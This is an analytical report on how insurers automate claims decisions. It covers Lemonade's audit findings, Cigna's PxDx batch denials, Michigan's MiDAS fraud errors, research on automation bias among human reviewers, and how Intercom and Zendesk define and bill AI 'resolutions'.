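Rules written as ordinary program code are deterministic, so a faulty rule is wrong every time. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025), which covers Lemonade's business from January 2021 to September 2022, cites all 116 car insurance policies in one sample because a time zone bug had shifted their start, renewal and end dates by up to a day. If an insurer used dates like these to reject claims on inactive policies, it would consistently refuse valid claims for losses in the missing period. The examiners did not report that this happened. A model can also be deterministic.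 A fraud classifier that nobody retrains can give the same claim the same score every time and still be wrong.

A deductible rule treats two $400 losses alike, no matter who suffered them, but other rules can be unfair even when software applies them perfectly. Lemonade's guidelines for home insurance excluded anyone whom an insurer had ever declined, cancelled or refused to renew. Illinois law rightly forbids refusing a customer for that reason alone, because such a rule repeats any unfair decision by an earlier insurer. The examiners also found that the company had declined a pet insurance customer solely because Google did not recognise the address, a problem that people in new buildings would be more likely to have.

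These rules decided who could buy insurance rather than who got paid, but claims rules can have the same faults. A written rule has the advantage that an examiner can read it. The Illinois examiners could quote the exclusion from the company's guidelines, but to find a similar bias in a model, they would have had to compare its decisions across many applicants.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the facts are correct, because they often come from the model that the rules are supposed to control. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims in a month and requires a handler to decide the 1,000 that exceed $500. The model misreads 2% of those amounts as $500 or less, so 20 claims bypass the handlers. An auditor who searches the records for claims above $500 that no handler approved would find nothing, because the records contain the misread amounts. Checking the invoices for a random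 sample of 300 claims recorded as small would still miss all 20 about half the time.

A confidence threshold might catch some of these claims. If 12 of the 20 had smudged invoices and low scores, handlers would see those 12. The other 8 would get past both safeguards, since the limit and the score depend on the same reading. The insurer would do better to ask claimants to type the amount and refer any claim where it differs from the model's reading. Claimants make typing errors too, but they will rarely match the model's.

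Fixed rules are therefore safer for rejections that depend on facts from outside the model, such as a policy's start date, provided that someone has tested the rules. When the model has to read or classify something before the rule can run, the rule is only as reliable as the model's output. Replacing a confidence threshold with a fixed rule may then make things worse, because it removes the only signal that the model was unsure. An insurer that has to automate such decisions should use both a threshold and a fixed rule, with an independent check on the facts that matter most.

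### Evidence that would settle the question

An insurer's public notices rarely contain enough detail to apply either test. Lloyds Bank's *Automated decisions* tells insurance customers that the bank makes some claims decisions automatically, based on the claim details, the chosen cover and the policy terms, and that they can ask for a review. That description would fit a fixed rule, a language model or a combination of the two.

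Decision logs are the best evidence. For each claim, a useful log records every value the routing step used, where each value came from, the confidence score, the condition that determined the route and the version of the rules in force. With such a log, an auditor can run both tests on real claims. If the insurer can't rerun old claims, the auditor can look for pairs of claims with the same recorded facts but different confidence scores and check whether they took different routes.

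The Illinois examination shows how much harder this is with ordinary claim files. Among 107 paid home insurance claims, four had too little documentation for the Illinois Department of Insurance to reconstruct what the company had done. In 35 of 109 paid pet claims, the company had not investigated thoroughly, and had paid the wrong amount or overlooked items on the invoice. The published report doesn't separate automated claims from those that staff handled, so the errors could have come from a model that misread invoices, a rule that dropped items, or a careless employee, and each would need a different remedy.

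Permissions show whether software can do something, which is stronger evidence than a statement that it doesn't. In a copy of the live system, an auditor can use the agent's own account to try to deny a claim or pay $5,000 without a handler's approval. If the system accepts the request, the promised limit depends on the agent's behaviour. If the system refuses every such request, the limit holds even if the agent is prompted to exceed it or misreads something.

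The auditor also needs to know who can change the rules. Lemonade averaged about 14 software releases a day in early 2020, and in its filing it described being able to modify claims handling quickly as an advantage over older insurers. Quick changes let a company fix a bad rule the same day, but they also mean that a description of its routing can soon be out of date. A change history should show who altered each limit or threshold, when, and who approved it. If a manager facing a backlog can lower the confidence threshold from 0.92 to 0.80 without anyone else's approval, the threshold gives claimants little protection. The history should also cover changes of model, because a new model may read the same invoices differently even if every rule stays the same.

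For Lemonade, the decisive evidence would be a list of the claims that AI Jim declined in 2020 and 2021, with the rule used for each rejection and the source of every value in that rule. The company kept its promise if every rejection depended only on policy dates from its records and amounts that customers had typed, but not if any depended on a fraud model's score. The company has automated more since then. In Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception* (2025), an executive said that Lemonade handled well over half of its pet claims instantly. Those claims involve vets' invoices, so it would be useful to know whether a model reads the amounts before any rule applies.

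## What human reviewers contribute

A decision log can show that a handler approved a refusal before it went out, but not whether the handler thought about the claim. A handler who confirms 200 recommended refusals without reading the files leaves the same approvals in the log as one who reads all 200 files before confirming.

### Signing and deciding

A person who signs adds a name to the software's decision. A person who decides would change it if the evidence called for that. Lawyers and researchers often call the first nominal review and the second meaningful review. To decide, a reviewer needs:

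- the claim file, and not only a summary of it
- enough time to read the file
- the competence to judge what it contains
- the authority to change the outcome
- no penalty for using that authority

Suppose a model recommends refusing the kitchen floor claim and summarizes it as "gradual leak, excluded under the policy." The plumber's note says that the hose split suddenly and that the dark stains on the boards came from an older leak. A reviewer who sees only the summary has no reason to disagree with the recommendation. A summary like the one in Project Nemo can help a reviewer navigate a file, but it can't replace the file, because the same misreading may have produced both the summary and the recommendation.

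A review process can penalize handlers for disagreeing with an automated decision even if nobody reprimands them. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing takes a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, a handler with a daily target loses time on every correction. Colorado's general law on automated decisions requires training, authority and attention to the primary evidence, but a company can meet those requirements and still give its reviewers too many cases.

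### Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", used a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna considered each one acceptable. If the diagnosis on a bill didn't match the list, the software marked the claim for denial. In this report's terms, that is a fixed rule, and it needs no language model.

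The marked claims then went to Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of them denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 15 years of full-time work at 15 minutes a claim.

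The savings depended on this speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, involving a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills than to deny them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it expected would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. At $200 per denial, ordinary review of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving.

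Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of the denials, for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could have corrected few of the mistakes.

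Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate but gives no alternative figure. It also says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

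Cigna also denies that PxDx is "powered by AI or an algorithm", in a statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denies that PxDx is an algorithm, but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Most programmers would call matching codes against a list an algorithm. The label matters little here, because a doctor can sign a recommendation without making the decision themselves, whatever kind of software produced it.

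Cigna's better argument is that if a test is unnecessary under its policy for the diagnosis on the bill, a doctor may have nothing to add, and the denial is correct even if it took a second. This assumes that the code on the bill contains everything relevant, which it didn't in van Terheyden's case. The published documents are good evidence that the doctors weren't deciding individual claims, but they don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, so they are weak evidence of how much harm this did.

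### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the most important ruling so far, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. The judge also found that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't challenge PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never reviewed their claims and those plaintiffs offered no evidence in reply.

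The judge let the other plaintiffs continue to argue that Cigna breached its duty to members of its health plans and that it broke a California law under which only licensed professionals may deny claims on grounds of medical necessity. Under the plans, a medical director was to make those decisions. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors approved the denials. In a passage that Hilton quotes, the judge rejected an interpretation that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

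The judge wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm. This clearly distinguishes signing from deciding, but it isn't a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The judge took the 1.2 seconds from the complaint, and at that stage a court has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026. Two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed October 29, 2026, as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients, with briefs running until March 2027. A similar lawsuit under way in Connecticut shares witnesses with this one. The depositions could establish how long the doctors took and what was on their screens.

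### Michigan's fraud findings

Cigna's documents can't be used to compare claims that a doctor examined with claims that nobody examined. Earlier figures from Michigan's unemployment agency seem to allow that comparison. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits and to impose penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement.

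The state first reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. Of those reviewed, 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then widened the review to cases with some staff involvement. According to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), it examined more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, and reversed about 44,000.

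Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that the agency had reversed 85% of 40,195 fully automated determinations and 44% of 22,589 determinations with some human involvement. Those figures add up to about 44,100 reversals among 62,784 cases, which agrees with the state's announcement.

The error rate was roughly half as high with human involvement, but nobody assigned the cases to the two groups at random, so staff may have received a different kind of case. If both groups began with the same mixture of cases, staff would have had to be impressively accurate to produce that difference. Of every 100 people MiDAS flagged, 85 were innocent and 15 were not. For the error rate among the remaining fraud findings to fall to 44%, staff would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent people while keeping all 15 of the others.

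The figures for the fully automated group suggest that the error rate depended heavily on the kind of case. If the 40,195 cases in that group include the 22,427 from the first review, the error rate was about 74% for the remaining cases and 93% for those in the first review. The rates differ by 19 points even though no person took part in either set of decisions.

The grouping of cases by staff involvement is also uncertain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) counted more than 20,000 fully automated cases and roughly 28,000 with "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from interviewing the claimant to mailing the letter. These counts are also hard to reconcile with the breakdown published later.

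Bad data may have affected the groups differently too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, which suggest that MiDAS accused people based on incomplete information because of a fault in importing data. A staff member looking at the same incomplete record might have made the same accusation. The review also excluded people who had appealed.

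The 44% is more informative than the gap between the groups. The agency later reversed nearly half of the fraud findings in which staff took part, whatever those staff did. The agency also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. MIRS News Service reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, which has been linked to MiDAS. Since August 2015, trained staff have had to make all fraud determinations, but this requirement only establishes who signs them.

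### Automation bias

Reviewers with time and authority may still follow a wrong recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A handler may refuse a valid claim because the model recommended refusal, or miss a problem because the model didn't flag it.

The best experiments come from medicine. In a randomized trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received correct suggestions for every case. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because both groups had AI advice, the gap reflects both that bad suggestions misled some doctors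 and that those doctors went without the help good suggestions would have given.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly. The session had opened with ten correct suggestions, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones. A claims model that is usually right would encourage the same trust in human reviewers.

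The effort of disagreeing also affects how well people review. In a 2025 randomized experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. The participants weren't handling insurance claims, so an insurer shouldn't expect the same numbers, but its claims handlers face similar pressures.

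One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who committed to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. When these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

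For claims handling, this suggests initially hiding the model's recommendation where independent judgment matters most, such as in proposed denials. The handler would read the plumber's note and record "sudden leak" before seeing that the model recommends refusal. If the handler disagreed with the model, the claim could go to a second handler, which would also address the stubbornness that the radiologists in Fogliato's study showed.

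### When reviewers do correct errors

Human reviewers don't always follow automated recommendations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child neglect see a computed risk score for each family. For a time, a software fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied those decisions in 2020 and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

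The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had their own information, including what the caller had told them, and could notice when a score didn't fit. Cigna's doctors, according to the former employees, had a list of mismatched codes. The contrast supports ranking the file first among the things a reviewer needs, although the Allegheny study observed real work without randomly assigning people to conditions.

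Review also helps more when the person is better at the task than the software. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone had outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both. An insurer therefore gains most by referring claims that its handlers judge better than the software, such as those that depend on a phone call with the plumber. Asking a handler to recheck 500 subtractions of the excess will mostly bore the handler and introduce a few mistakes.

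### How many cases six handlers can review

Suppose a claims team has six handlers who each spend seven hours a day on reviews. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the team can review 168 cases a day.

If the software refers 240 cases a day, the handlers can spend only 10.5 minutes on each if they are to keep up. They would probably drop the slowest steps first, such as ringing the plumber or opening the older photographs, and those are the steps most likely to reveal that the model was wrong. If they spend 15 minutes on each case instead, 72 cases are left over every day. After ten working days the backlog is 720 cases, and a new claimant waits more than four working days before anyone opens the file.

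The insurer could hire three more handlers, since 240 cases need 60 hours of review a day and six people supply 42. It could also lower the confidence threshold so that the software refers only 168 cases. That would shorten the queue, but the software would decide 72 more cases a day alone, all with less certainty than the cases it already decides alone. The threshold formula treats the cost of a review and the reviewer's error rate as fixed, but both rise when the team is overloaded, so a threshold that made sense at 160 referrals a day may be wrong at 240.

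Targets can shorten reviews even without a queue. A later ProPublica article describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorization request and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Day, a Cigna reviewer, recalled medical directors telling her that they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. A scorecard that counts only cleared cases favors doctors who sign without opening the files, because they can clear more cases in the same time.

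### What an override rate can hide

Companies often measure human review by the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers change. A rate of 2% may mean either that the software is nearly always right or that reviewers have stopped checking its recommendations. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 recommendations in each column.

| | Good model, attentive reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
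|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 21 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers correct | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions sent to claimants | 1 | 80 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 48 | 10 |

The last row of the table separates the two. A planted case is a test claim with a known correct answer, which the insurer puts in the ordinary queue with a wrong recommendation attached. For example, it could copy an old burst-hose claim, change the names and recommend refusing it as a slow leak. Airport security does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

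The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of the model's error rate. If reviewers catch 20% of planted errors and override 2% of real recommendations, the model is probably wrong in about 2% ÷ 0.20 = 10% of cases. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and that reviewers rarely override a correct recommendation. The estimate is also imprecise with only 50 planted cases. Catching 10 of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate of 11% to 33%, and so with a model error rate of roughly 6% to 18%.

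A high override rate is also ambiguous, since some handlers may be overruling a good model. The insurer should plant some cases in which the recommendation is correct but looks doubtful. If every planted recommendation were wrong, a handler who rejected them all would get a perfect score. For real claims, the insurer can have a second handler decide a random sample without seeing the recommendation or the first handler's decision, then investigate the claims on which the two handlers differ.

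Planting errors may make reviewers more attentive. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Handlers checking a model that is wrong once in 100 claims face the same difficulty. Regularly planting errors gives them more to find, but the measured catch rate then applies to reviewers who work with planted errors, and it may fall if the insurer stops planting errors.

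Reviewing five planted cases a day would take the six handlers 75 minutes in total, or 3% of their time, and the test would produce 50 results in two weeks. The software has to block any payment or letter on a planted case, and managers should use the results to fix workloads and screens before they blame individuals. They should also keep planting cases during a backlog, when handlers are most likely to start signing without reading.

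## What counts as a resolution

Override rates and planted cases cover only the claims that reach a person. Companies more often advertise the share of cases that software closed without human involvement, and the same records can produce very different figures depending on what counts as a resolution.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims in a month. A bot takes the first report for 900 of them, and the other 100 claimants phone a handler. The insurer's fixed rules let the software finish 600 of the 900. The software still sends 180 of those to staff, perhaps because their confidence scores are low, and the other 420 close without staff. The software pays 300 of these and declines 50. The remaining 70 claimants stop replying, so it closes their files. Later, the insurer reopens 40 of the 350 decided claims and changes the outcome.

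| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 ÷ 1,000 | How often does software take the first report? |
| 70% | 420 ÷ 600 | Of the claims that software may finish, how many close without staff? |
| 42% | 420 ÷ 1,000 | Of all claims, how many close without staff? |
| 35% | 350 ÷ 1,000 | Of all claims, how many does software decide? |
| 31% | (350 − 40) ÷ 1,000 | Of all claims, how many does software decide without the insurer later changing the outcome? |

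All five percentages are correct, and an advertisement could describe any of them as the share of claims that AI "handles".

Some of these rates can rise while the service gets worse. Suppose the insurer tightens its rules so that the software is allowed to finish only 400 claims, and 340 of those close without staff. The 70% rate rises to 85%, although the software closes 80 fewer claims. If the insurer instead adds ten questions to the bot's form, and 30 people who would have reached a handler give up, the 42% rate rises to 45%. The 35% rate stays the same because the software hasn't decided any more claims.

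The 31% figure is closest to what most readers would understand by "resolution rate". But it does not measure how many decisions were correct, because a claimant whom the software wrongly refused may never complain.

### Five terms and how to calculate them

The table gives the usual meaning of each term. Companies depart from these meanings, so a published rate needs its own definition.

| Term | Numerator | Denominator | Waiting period |
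|---|---|---|---|
| Automated intake | Claims whose first report software takes | All reported claims | None |
| Deflection | Requests that a bot or help page answers before they become work for staff | All requests for help, often an estimate | Usually none |
| Containment | Conversations that end without reaching a person | Conversations that software took part in | Usually until the conversation times out |
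| Straight-through processing | Claims that go from report to payment or closure with no human step | All claims, or only those that the rules allow software to finish | None, unless the insurer subtracts reopened claims |
| Resolution | Cases that the company counts as solved without staff | Usually cases that software took part in | Anything from none to several days |

The automated intake rate measures only the share of claim reports that software takes. A bot that records every report and passes them all to a human handler has an intake rate of 100%, even though it decides no claims.

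Deflection doesn't appear in the example, because people who never file a claim aren't among the 1,000. If a policyholder with a $400 loss reads on the insurer's website that the deductible is $500 and doesn't file, the page has saved everyone time. But the insurer's deflection rate improves just as much if the page wrongly persuades someone that burst hoses aren't covered. The insurer also has to guess how many of the page's readers would otherwise have called. Deflection can still be a sensible goal. A consultant on the customer forum of Intercom, which sells customer service software, values it above resolution because over half the cases he saw came from user errors or unread instructions.

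The containment rate depends on the denominator. The bot took part in 900 of the 1,000 invented claims and contained 420 of them, so the rate is 420 ÷ 900, or 47%. Dividing by all 1,000 claims would give 42%.

Straight-through processing is ambiguous because insurers can define "closure" differently. An insurer would report 42% if it counted every closed file, including those of the 70 people who gave up, but 35% if it counted only payments and refusals.

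The waiting period determines how many failures the insurer has time to notice. Suppose the insurer learns of 15 of the 40 changed decisions within three days and the other 25 over the next six months. After three days, it would report that 33.5% of claims had a decision that lasted. The figure falls to 31% only after six months, and by then the insurer may have published the higher figure.

### Intercom's confirmed and assumed resolutions

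Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin, which answers customers by chat, email and phone. The standard price for chat and email is $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves, so the bill depends on what counts as a resolution.

Intercom counts two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "OK thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after the answer without asking for more help. Intercom acknowledges that assumed resolutions include customers who leave because the answer frustrated them. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, Intercom doesn't charge.

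A conversation counts as a resolution only if Fin gives an actual answer, so replying to a greeting isn't enough. Suppose the owner of the flooded kitchen asks Fin, her insurer's bot, whether her policy covers a burst hose. If Fin answers that the policy covers sudden leaks and she closes the window, Intercom records an assumed resolution. If Fin asks when the leak started and she closes the window, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing, although she may be equally frustrated in both cases.

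Intercom describes the resolution rate as the percentage of conversations that Fin resolves "without human involvement". Under its detailed rules, however, a conversation still counts as resolved when an employee joins it or closes it by hand, as long as Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help.

This rule can put the reported rate well above a customer's own count. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a forum post by an Intercom customer, describes a check of four weeks of conversations. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom's software had marked 16 of those as resolved, a rate of 40%. The customer read the 16 and judged that Fin had not solved 9 of them, which leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently by mistake). Forty conversations at one company are weak evidence about Fin's usual performance.

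Companies can set Fin to collect information before it hands a conversation to a person. According to Intercom's FAQ, if a customer asks for a person and then goes silent without supplying the information, the conversation "is still marked as resolved" and Intercom charges for it. Elsewhere on the same page, Intercom promises not to charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human agent "at any point". The two statements conflict, but the first is more specific, so it is more likely to describe what the billing software does.

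A claimant might ask for a handler, be unable to find her policy number because the paperwork is under water, and give up. Her conversation would raise the resolution rate even though she explicitly asked for more help and received none.

Intercom also charges for some conversations that it doesn't call resolutions. In March 2026 it announced a move from billing for resolutions to billing for "outcomes". One kind of outcome is a procedure handoff, in which Fin follows steps set up by the company using it and then passes the case to staff or another workflow. An insurer might have Fin collect the plumber's note and photographs of the floor before a handler takes over. Intercom charges $0.99 for a procedure handoff but says the handoff doesn't affect the resolution rate.

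A company that uses Intercom's Fin can therefore have two rates. If Fin resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations and completes planned handoffs in another 100, the resolution rate is 60% and the outcome rate is 70%. The outcome rate fairly measures how often Fin did what the company set it up to do, but it would be a misleading measure of how much work staff no longer have to do.

The denominator of the outcome rate is unclear too. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting*, Intercom's guide to its own statistics, defines the rate as the percentage of conversations involving Fin that ended in an outcome, "out of all conversations". If Fin takes part in 800 of a company's 1,000 conversations and 480 of the 800 end in an outcome, the rate is 60% if the denominator is conversations involving Fin and 48% if it is all conversations.

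Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67%. The announcement doesn't split this into confirmed and assumed resolutions, although Intercom's reporting tool shows each customer both figures. It also doesn't explain how Intercom calculated the average. If every company counts equally, a shop with 50 conversations a month affects the result as much as an airline with 50,000.

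### Zendesk's three tiers

On May 18, 2026, Intercom's competitor Zendesk introduced new rules that sort conversations into three tiers. A customer's silence isn't enough to put a conversation in the top tier.

For a verified resolution, the software must answer the customer's question, and the customer must not ask for more help in the next 72 hours. Zendesk then uses a language model to evaluate whether the conversation satisfactorily resolved the request. Conversations that fail this check are contained resolutions. The third tier, assisted escalation, covers conversations in which the software helped, perhaps by confirming the customer's identity, but a person finished the job. Only verified resolutions count against the allowance that a company has paid for.

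Suppose a claimant asks three times why her payment is late, gets the same link to a help page each time, and then leaves. Intercom counts this as an assumed resolution unless Fin detects her frustration or treats her repeated question as a request for more help. Under Zendesk's rules, the language model should classify the conversation as contained because nobody answered her question. Checking whether the question was answered separates containment from resolution much better than relying on the claimant's silence.

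The check is limited because the model reads only the text. A contributor to Intercom's forum pointed out that a customer may leave happy after reading that a refund is on its way, even if the payment never went through. A model reading the same message can't tell that the payment failed either. Similarly, the software might confidently but wrongly tell a claimant that her policy excludes burst hoses. If she believes it and thanks the bot, the conversation looks complete, and a model without access to the policy is unlikely to catch the error. Zendesk's description of the check gives no error rate.

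A 72-hour wait is long enough for a password reset, since the customer will find out within minutes whether the new password works, but it is too short for most insurance claims. A claimant may not notice a missing payment for a week, and Nick van Terheyden needed seven months to overturn Cigna's refusal to pay for his blood test.

Zendesk's terms could also mislead a reader. Zendesk defines automated resolutions as requests that an AI agent resolved "without any escalation to a human agent", but lists assisted escalations as one of the three tiers of automated resolution. A company that added up all three tiers would be counting work that its staff had finished.

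The table compares the two sets of rules. For Zendesk, the third and fifth rows are inferences from the wording of the tiers.

| What happens | Intercom | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gets an answer and writes "that helped" | Confirmed resolution, charged | Verified if it passes the check |
| Customer gets an answer and leaves | Assumed resolution, charged | Verified or contained, depending on the check |
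| Customer leaves after a clarifying question | Abandoned, no charge | Probably contained |
| Customer asks for a person and gets one | Escalation, no charge | Assisted escalation, doesn't use the allowance |
| Customer asks for a person, then goes silent while Fin collects information | Resolution, charged | Fits none of the tiers |
| Software collects facts, then hands over as planned | Procedure handoff, charged, outside the resolution rate | Assisted escalation, doesn't use the allowance |
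| Customer returns to the same conversation a week later for more help | Intercom removes the resolution and the charge | Rules don't cover this |

A company that switched from one vendor to the other could therefore see its resolution rate change considerably, even if the new software gave customers the same answers.

### What payment per resolution rewards

Intercom argues that charging for results ties its revenue to Fin's performance and makes the price easy to compare with the cost of staff. This is an advantage over charging per message, where a vendor would earn more from a worse bot that needs ten messages than from a good one that needs two.

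However, the vendor earns money for whatever meets the definition. Suppose a vendor charged the invented insurer $0.99 per resolution. The bill would be $415.80 if every claim closed without staff counted, $346.50 if only decided claims counted, and $306.90 if the vendor also subtracted decisions that the insurer later changed. The first bill includes 110 claims that the last does not, which either the claimants abandoned or the software decided wrongly and the insurer later corrected. Under the loosest definition, the vendor earns as much from each of these as from a claim the software handled well, so it can increase its revenue by making staff harder to reach as well as by improving the software.

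Buyers normally have a reason to object when a vendor counts abandoned cases as resolutions, because they pay for each one. A shop that annoys its customers also loses sales. An insurer has less reason to object, because when someone gives up on a valid $1,300 claim, it pays a $0.99 resolution fee and saves $1,300. It may lose the customer at renewal, but until then the vendor and the insurer both gain from the failure to resolve the claim. Payment per resolution is therefore riskier in claims handling than in most customer service.

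Charging for planned handoffs removes one bad incentive. Previously, Intercom earned nothing when Fin collected the facts and passed a case to staff, even if the company using Fin had set it up that way. Intercom therefore earned more when companies let Fin finish cases alone. Now it earns $0.99 either way, which suits insurers that want a human handler to make every refusal.

Under the new rule, Intercom charges for a handoff if the instruction to hand off is part of a procedure, but not if it is a general escalation rule for the whole account. An insurer that sends 300 injury claims to handlers could therefore pay $297 or nothing, depending on where it writes the instruction. The procedure may be worth the money if Fin gathers useful evidence before the handoff. If the insurer only wants claimants to reach a person quickly, the general rule is cheaper and probably better for the claimants.

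Intercom cancels a resolution and removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, which partly offsets the incentive to count silence as success. This policy is more generous than a 72-hour limit because it applies even if the customer returns two months later, in a different billing period.

This measure misses customers who get back in touch outside the original conversation. If they email or phone, that contact is a new conversation, so the original one stays resolved. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked other Intercom users what happens in such cases, but nobody in the thread reported how often they occur. The poster was considering building a product to audit them and so had an interest in finding a problem.

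One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions several times and typically found only a handful where the customer was still struggling. Some of those customers had come back through another channel and immediately asked for a person. The participant mostly blamed customers for not following good instructions, which may be right, but a customer who couldn't follow the instructions still has the problem.

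This result is much better than the 9 failures in 16 that bosbeest found. The two companies may have set up Fin differently, and they probably judged it differently. bosbeest didn't count a conversation as Fin's success if staff had solved the problem, whereas the later participant was looking for customers who still needed help.

At a presentation in May 2025, Intercom announced a stricter rule, under which a conversation wouldn't count as a resolution if an employee replied after Fin's answer. It soon withdrew the statement as a mistake, and bosbeest suspected that someone at Intercom had feared abuse. That fear would have been reasonable, because a customer could have avoided every charge by having an employee write "Anything else?" after each of Fin's answers. A rule that ignored such messages but recognized real help from staff would be fairer to both sides, though someone would have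 to tell the two apart.

Zendesk's check removes the direct financial reward for conversations in which the customer just stops replying, because contained conversations don't use up the paid allowance. But Zendesk supplies the check and earns more when more conversations pass it. That doesn't make the check lenient, but a buyer should have its own staff read a sample of verified conversations before relying on the count.

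### Reading the insurers' figures

Insurers tend to report claims rather than conversations, which makes their figures easier to interpret. But their definitions of a resolution are much shorter than the software vendors', often a single sentence.

The 49.7% that Allianz reports for German pet insurance is a straight-through processing rate. The denominator seems to be all German pet claims in 2025, so the figure is comparable with the invented insurer's 42% or 35%, not with its 70%. Allianz doesn't report how many of the automated claims it paid in full, paid in part, declined or later reopened, or whether any closed because the customer stopped replying.

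Most of the automated claims probably ended in payment. Allianz says that customers with simple claims received their money within a few hours, and German law makes it easier to automate a decision that grants the claimant's request. But the software could also have refused or reduced some claims. A claim for an €80 vet's bill could count as fully automated even if the software paid only €30.

Lemonade has published several percentages that are easy to confuse. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, states that AI Jim takes the first notice of loss 96% of the time. It also states that "roughly 55%" of claims were automated, with instant or near-instant processing from start to finish. The 96% is an intake rate, and the 55% is a straight-through processing rate. Separate software handles over half of customer inquiries, such as requests to add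 a spouse to a policy, but this figure doesn't cover claims.

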